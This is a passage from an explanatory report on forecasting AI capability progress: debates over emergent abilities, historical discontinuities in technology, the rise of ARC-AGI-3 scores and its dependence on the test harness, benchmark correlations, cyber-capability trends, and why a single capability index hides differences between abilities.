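| 1 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 83% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 93% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 98% | 78% | 0.2 |

Someone who followed only the 50-step task would see no change for a year and then a rise to 51% within two years. The shorter tasks and the count of mistakes give plenty of warning. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because at a success rate of 0.5% there is a 60% chance that 100 attempts produce no successes.

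### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated sudden jumps in AI capability in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. They collected examples from earlier studies of several model families. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

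One of their examples shows how badly an extrapolation can fail. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test called Word in Context, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had suggested.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. The explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 50-step task. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability about p^L. A smooth rise in p then looks like a sudden rise in accuracy.

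"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers showed steady improvement with model size. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, were doing better than chance.

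"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. This alone is weak evidence that the metrics create the jumps, since popular metrics would account for many of the claims anyway. A better test kept the tasks and models the same and changed only the metric. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer.

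Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any. Networks that recognise handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but the improvement looked abrupt when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several digits in a row correctly.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss was improving while the models' scores were near chance. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't need a long exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have real emergent abilities.

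Later experiments suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their training loss and found that performance on MMLU began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same threshold appeared when performance was measured by the Brier score or by the probability of the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error, so chance during training can determine whether a model acquires an ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*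 (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

These studies plot ability against model size, compute or loss, not time, which is their most important limitation for a forecaster. Wei and colleagues compare PaLM versions with 62 and 540 billion parameters, which differ about tenfold in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. An ability that appears between the two sizes may look sudden on their chart but still take more than a year to arrive.

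### Jumps in older technologies

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often ability itself jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrives. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate at 10 to 100 years, large above that, and robust if the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend.

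AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that ten events caused large, robust discontinuities. Twelve trends, or 32%, contained at least one such discontinuity. Two of the biggest jumps came from nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend in 1858.

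Other famous advances produced small jumps or none. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs' ratings never jumped ahead of their earlier trend by as much as ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current period of AI research, didn't produce a jump that large in error rates either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

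The researchers describe their results, including the 32%, as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. However, they studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, were no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. The size of a jump depends on the curve that the researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster.

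The ECI has the same problem. Its frontier rose by 10.1 points in the six months to September 2024. That is about 15 months of progress at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the earlier period, but more than 30 years of progress at the rate of the preceding year, when the frontier gained 0.3 points.

AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI above an "extremely low base rate", but it considers the question open. That base rate is less reassuring than it seems. At 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a sudden gain of about 150 points, more than three times the frontier's whole rise since GPT-4. A jump that put AI three years ahead of trend would ruin most current forecasts but be too small for the study to count.

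### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. At least two members of the public solved each game on their first encounter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra, which was released in September. Over the same six months, the ECI frontier stayed near its trend.

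The scoring could produce part of this contrast. For each level that an AI completes, it receives

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Four invented players show how these rules combine:

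| Levels completed, out of five | Actions compared with a person | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 times | 5% |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 30% |
| 5 | 1.25 times | 64% |

Each player is moderately better than the one before, yet the scores resemble the record from March to September. The squared penalty probably isn't the main cause of the recorded rise, though. ARC Prize observes that once a frontier AI understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so scores would rise mostly because the systems understand more games and get further in them.

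ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". Whether Astra's own gain was unusually large depends on the scale. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, steady progress multiplies the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by a constant factor. OpenAI's models can be compared in this way using figures from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026):

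| Model | Score | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 0.002 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.0043 | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 | 20 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 | 20 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 7 percentage points and Astra gained 55, but the two steps are the same size on this scale. If the pace changed, it changed one model before the announcement of a step change.

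An ordinary threshold crossing still doesn't explain the whole rise. On FrontierMath, a difference of about 3 ECI points corresponded to an increase in score from 8% to 19%, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. At that rate, the ECI frontier's gain of 8.4 points between March and September would have raised an ARC-AGI-3 score of 0.5% only to about 7.5%. This is a rough comparison based on two small models, but the actual score was far higher. Either ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually steep test, or skill at learning new games improved much faster than the average skill in the ECI.

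### One model, two scores

The September results also clearly show that a score can depend on how the model is tested. A harness is the software used to test a model, and it determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

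Depending on how much reasoning testers allowed, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% circulated widely after the launch, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it mixes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored up to 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

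Other results show how much the set-up can matter. OpenAI found that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the official test understated its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation had reported an even larger effect on a variant of one game, where a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

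The way a model sees the game can also matter. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the opening level of one game in several forms. When it received the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. People take about 10. Banwait ran only a single trial, so the exact counts mean little.

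The difference between Astra's two scores is therefore a measurement effect. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% looks more like a threshold crossing, because scores of 7.8% and 30.2% came in between. A jump in general ability is hard to reconcile with the ECI. TNW also reports that Astra did no better than its predecessor on another broad index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

These results can't show whether the narrower skill of learning unfamiliar games jumped. To find out, researchers would need a graded measure of that skill, like the 5-step tasks in the first table, that could detect improvement while the scores were still near zero. The scores also don't show how much developers trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether by accident or on purpose. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code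 in its reasoning although it wasn't in the prompt.

### Adding jumps to the invented model

To represent a threshold crossing, the modeller keeps the update rule, with C rising by 10 a year, and adds a formula that turns C into a success rate, as in the 50-step example. To guard against measurement effects, the modeller has to specify the scoring and the harness when defining the milestone. If the milestone were a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with no harness specified, Astra would have reached it with one harness and missed it with the other.

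Jumps in ability require a new rule. Suppose C gains 40 points with probability 1/4 each year and otherwise gains nothing. The average gain is still 10 a year, but C is no longer certain to reach the milestone of 100 in year 10, as it is with fixed steps. It now needs three jumps, because two bring it only to 80. C has a 10% chance of reaching 100 within five years and a 24% chance of still being below 100 after 15 years.

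The table compares this with the coin-flip version from the first section and with a mixed version, in which C gains 5 points every year and another 20 with probability 1/4. The average gain is 10 in every column.

| Milestone reached by | Fixed steps | Coin flip (5 or 15) | Jumps of 40 | 5 a year plus jumps of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Year 8 | 0% | 14% | 32% | 32% |
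| Year 10 | 100% | 62% | 47% | 47% |
| Year 12 | 100% | 93% | 61% | 84% |
| Year 15 | 100% | over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| Year 20 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

With jumps of 40, the average wait is 12 years rather than 10, because the index doesn't pass the milestone until the third jump, which takes it to 120. Any milestone from 81 to 120 gives the same dates, but moving the milestone from 80 to 81 adds four years to the average wait.

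The investment modifier also becomes ambiguous. If doubling investment makes jumps twice as likely, the average wait falls from 12 years to 6. If it makes them twice as large, two jumps are enough and the average wait is 8 years.

Past progress is a poor guide to future progress in this model. After five years, 24% of observers will have seen no progress, 40% will have seen an average of 8 points a year, and 26% will have seen an average of 16. None will have seen the model's long-run average of 10. A year without a jump brings the milestone no closer, so an observer who knows the rule and has waited five years without seeing a jump still expects to wait another 12 years for the milestone.

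The version in which all progress comes from rare jumps doesn't fit the recent record, since the ECI frontier has gained at least 6 points in every half year since September 2024. The mixed version is more plausible. Two years of steady gains can't rule out a jump that comes once in four years on average, because any two-year period has a 56% chance of containing no such jump.

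## What does a single number hide about different abilities?

In 2026, AI systems improved much faster at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games than on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model with one index can't represent that difference, because it makes every ability move with C. How much this matters depends on how closely abilities move together, which researchers have measured by comparing the scores of many systems on many tests.

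### Scores on different tests rise together

A system that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that systems ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Scores on different kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as scores on benchmarks of the same kind.

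Principal component analysis measures how well one number can summarize many test scores. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 language models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks that included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm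 of training compute.

Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Ruan and colleagues cite a study by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and one by Burnell and others in which it took three factors to explain 82% on a different set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

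A larger 2025 analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used the data behind the ECI, which fits one capability value to all of a system's scores. The first component explained only about half of the variation. Differences in the data probably explain some of the gap between this result and the 2024 one. Epoch AI used newer and more varied tests and had to estimate missing scores, while Ruan and colleagues had over 99% of theirs.

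The second component was weak, at the border of statistical significance, but easy to recognise. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's models at the other.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. One underlying ability may improve performance at everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

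The pattern still held in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index built only from software engineering tests, Fable led by 167 to 164. A forecaster using the overall index to predict automated coding would therefore pick the wrong leader.

### How a shared trend inflates the correlations

Abilities can look unified just because newer systems are better at everything. Suppose there are ten abilities and each gains 10 points a year. Every new model also departs from the trend by about 5 points in each ability, and the ten departures are unrelated. The correlation between any two abilities is then

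variance due to release date ÷ (variance due to release date + 25)

The 25 is the variance of the departures, 5². The result depends on how widely the models' release dates are spread:

| Models released over | Correlation between two abilities | Share of variation one component explains |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 10% |
| One year | 0.25 | 33% |
| Two years | 0.57 | 61% |
| Five years | 0.89 | 90% |

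The abilities here have only the date in common, yet a single number seems to describe them almost perfectly over five years. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and systems that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. A wide range of training compute has the same effect, which matters for the 2024 study because its models differed greatly in size.

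The shared trend is real, so one number can track the frontier over several years. It is much less useful for comparing systems released within a few months of each other. It could also stop tracking the frontier if developers, or AI systems doing their research, improved some abilities and neglected others. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most skills outside AI research. If so, an index driven by automated research could rise quickly while most other abilities lagged.

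### Cyber ability and research work in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures cyber ability separately. It gives models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and tracks the length of task they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or increasing 2.8-fold each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, well exceeded both trends.

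On METR's software tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview barely changed the doubling time. AISI calculates that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months without that model and every 4.0 months with it. Cyber ability seems to have moved further from its trend, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

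OpenAI's records of its own research work seem to point the other way. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated from them that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes during the first seven months of 2026, and that July was similar to the average for the whole period. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, he would have expected that success rate on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

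These months can also be read as a period of improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose between January and July in several difficulty categories. Newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, show large gains on long tasks. The first two rows below come from OpenAI. The last two come from a rough calculation that places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws METR's S-shaped curve through them.

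| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months and the 80% horizon by only 1.3. Agents became much better at long tasks but stayed unreliable at short ones, so Naam's reading is compatible with OpenAI's gains. The 80% figures are extrapolated from much longer tasks and could easily be wrong. But in his November update in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

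Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement since March may not come from better models.

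### Ten abilities in place of one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores abilities separately. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI. The last column of this table, which is not from the paper, shows what the scores would be if every ability gained as much in the 29 months after GPT-5 as it had in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, up to the maximum of 10.

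| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | January 2028 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
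| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **71** |

Someone who knew only the totals would see a gain of 30 points, expect 87 in January 2028 and predict AGI in early 2029. Extrapolating each ability separately gives a total of 71 in January 2028, and the total never passes 77 because three abilities aren't improving. The second forecast isn't realistic either, since a developer could start working on memory at any time. But the same scores can lead to a date for AGI or to no date at all, depending on whether the forecaster adds them up before or after extrapolating.

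The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that cannot store new memories loses only 10 points out of 100, and asks whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also draws attention to the use of an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be much stricter, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and so hide all the progress between them.

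### A safety rule that depends on one ability

Averages cause the most trouble when a rule concerns a particular danger. Suppose system A scores 80 in cyber and 20 in biology, system B scores 20 in cyber and 80 in biology, and a safety rule requires extra protection for any system that scores 75 or more in cyber. The rule applies to A but not to B. A model that averages the two scores into one index gives both systems 50, so any rule based on that index has to treat them alike.

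Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. A system with 75 in cyber and nothing in biology averages 37.5, so the threshold for the average would have to be 37.5 to catch every system that is dangerous in cyber. It would then also catch B, as well as a harmless system with 40 in each. With ten abilities instead of two, the threshold would have to be 7.5.

The dates differ just as much. Suppose A's developer starts from zero and gains 16 points a year in cyber and 4 in biology. The average rises by 10 a year, as in the invented model, and reaches 50 in year 5.

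| Milestone | Year in which A's developer reaches it |
|---|---|
| 75 in cyber | 4.7 |
| Average of 75 | 7.5 |
| 75 in both | 18.8 |

If B's developer progresses at the opposite rates, it doesn't reach 75 in cyber until year 18.8. Both developers have the same index every year, so a regulator couldn't work out from any amount of index data which of them will need the extra protection in year 4.7.

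### What a system can do depends on the budget

A system can also achieve more if someone pays for it to work longer or try again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 significant problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The AI must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of compute and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none.

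Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. It reports that Astra solved five problems across all attempts for a total of over $220,000, compared with two for about $20,000 in the official run. That is two and a half times as many solutions for about 11 times the money. The three extra solutions cost at least $363 each, more than the official limit allowed, but the larger budget may not fully explain them because the set-up also varied.

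Going by the costs Epoch AI lists, the successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, so almost all the money went on failed ones. If someone could have predicted which problems Astra would solve, its ability would have looked far less expensive.

The low official score is also weak evidence of what AI could achieve soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

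AISI deliberately limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber tests, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its larger simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that results would still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a trend measured under a fixed limit may also understate how fast ability is growing for users who can pay for more.

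A modeller can include spending by adding a second term to the index:

usable capability = C + s × log10(budget ÷ standard budget)

Here s is the number of points that a tenfold budget adds. If s is 5 in the invented model, a user who pays 100 times the standard amount gains 10 points and reaches the milestone in year 9 instead of year 10. But s probably differs between abilities. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as in Lean, and much less when a person has to check them.

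### Copies, speed and adoption

The total work that AI does can grow while the index stays the same. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a system instead of 100, it can get up to ten times as much done, but C doesn't change. Running each copy twice as fast doubles that output. The time horizon doesn't measure this extra speed either.

At OpenAI, these quantities have recently changed much faster than the index. Infobae reports that in October each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At 15 points a year, the ECI frontier would have gained about 6 points in that time. More capable agents presumably explain part of the increase, as do the researchers' habits and the company's willingness to pay.

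Adoption outside the laboratories can be slower than growth in capability. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a Princeton researcher's keynote at a machine learning conference, argues that no milestone reached in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, because real-world use depends on more than capability. A forecaster interested in jobs would need a separate curve for adoption. If the index reaches the milestone in year 10 and another 10% of all firms adopt the technology each year after that, half of them won't be using it until year 15.

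### What several indices cost

The basic model has four numbers to estimate, but a version with ten separate abilities has up to 40. If progress in one ability can help another, there are also 90 possible effects to estimate, one from each ability to each of the other nine. There is usable data on few of these effects. None of the eight tests behind the 2024 study, for example, required an AI model to break into a network or guide someone through laboratory work.

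Different abilities don't always share a unit. AISI tracks cyber ability in minutes of expert time. One of its main results in biology is that non-experts with AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. To average the two, a modeller has to choose how to convert one into the other, and the data don't determine the right conversion.

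More indices also give a forecast more ways to be wrong. If a forecaster gives ten independent ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value, there is a 65% chance that at least one misses. Readers lose the simple ranking that makes one number attractive, because A and B from the safety example can't be ranked until someone says which ability matters.

It is therefore usually better to add an index only where a milestone or a rule depends on it. A model of cyber regulation needs one index for cyber and perhaps one for everything else. The two lanes in Intelligence Rising are a similar compromise. But merging abilities afterwards hides their differences again. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* to two dimensions, and neither includes vision or hearing. Those two abilities account for a third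 of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.
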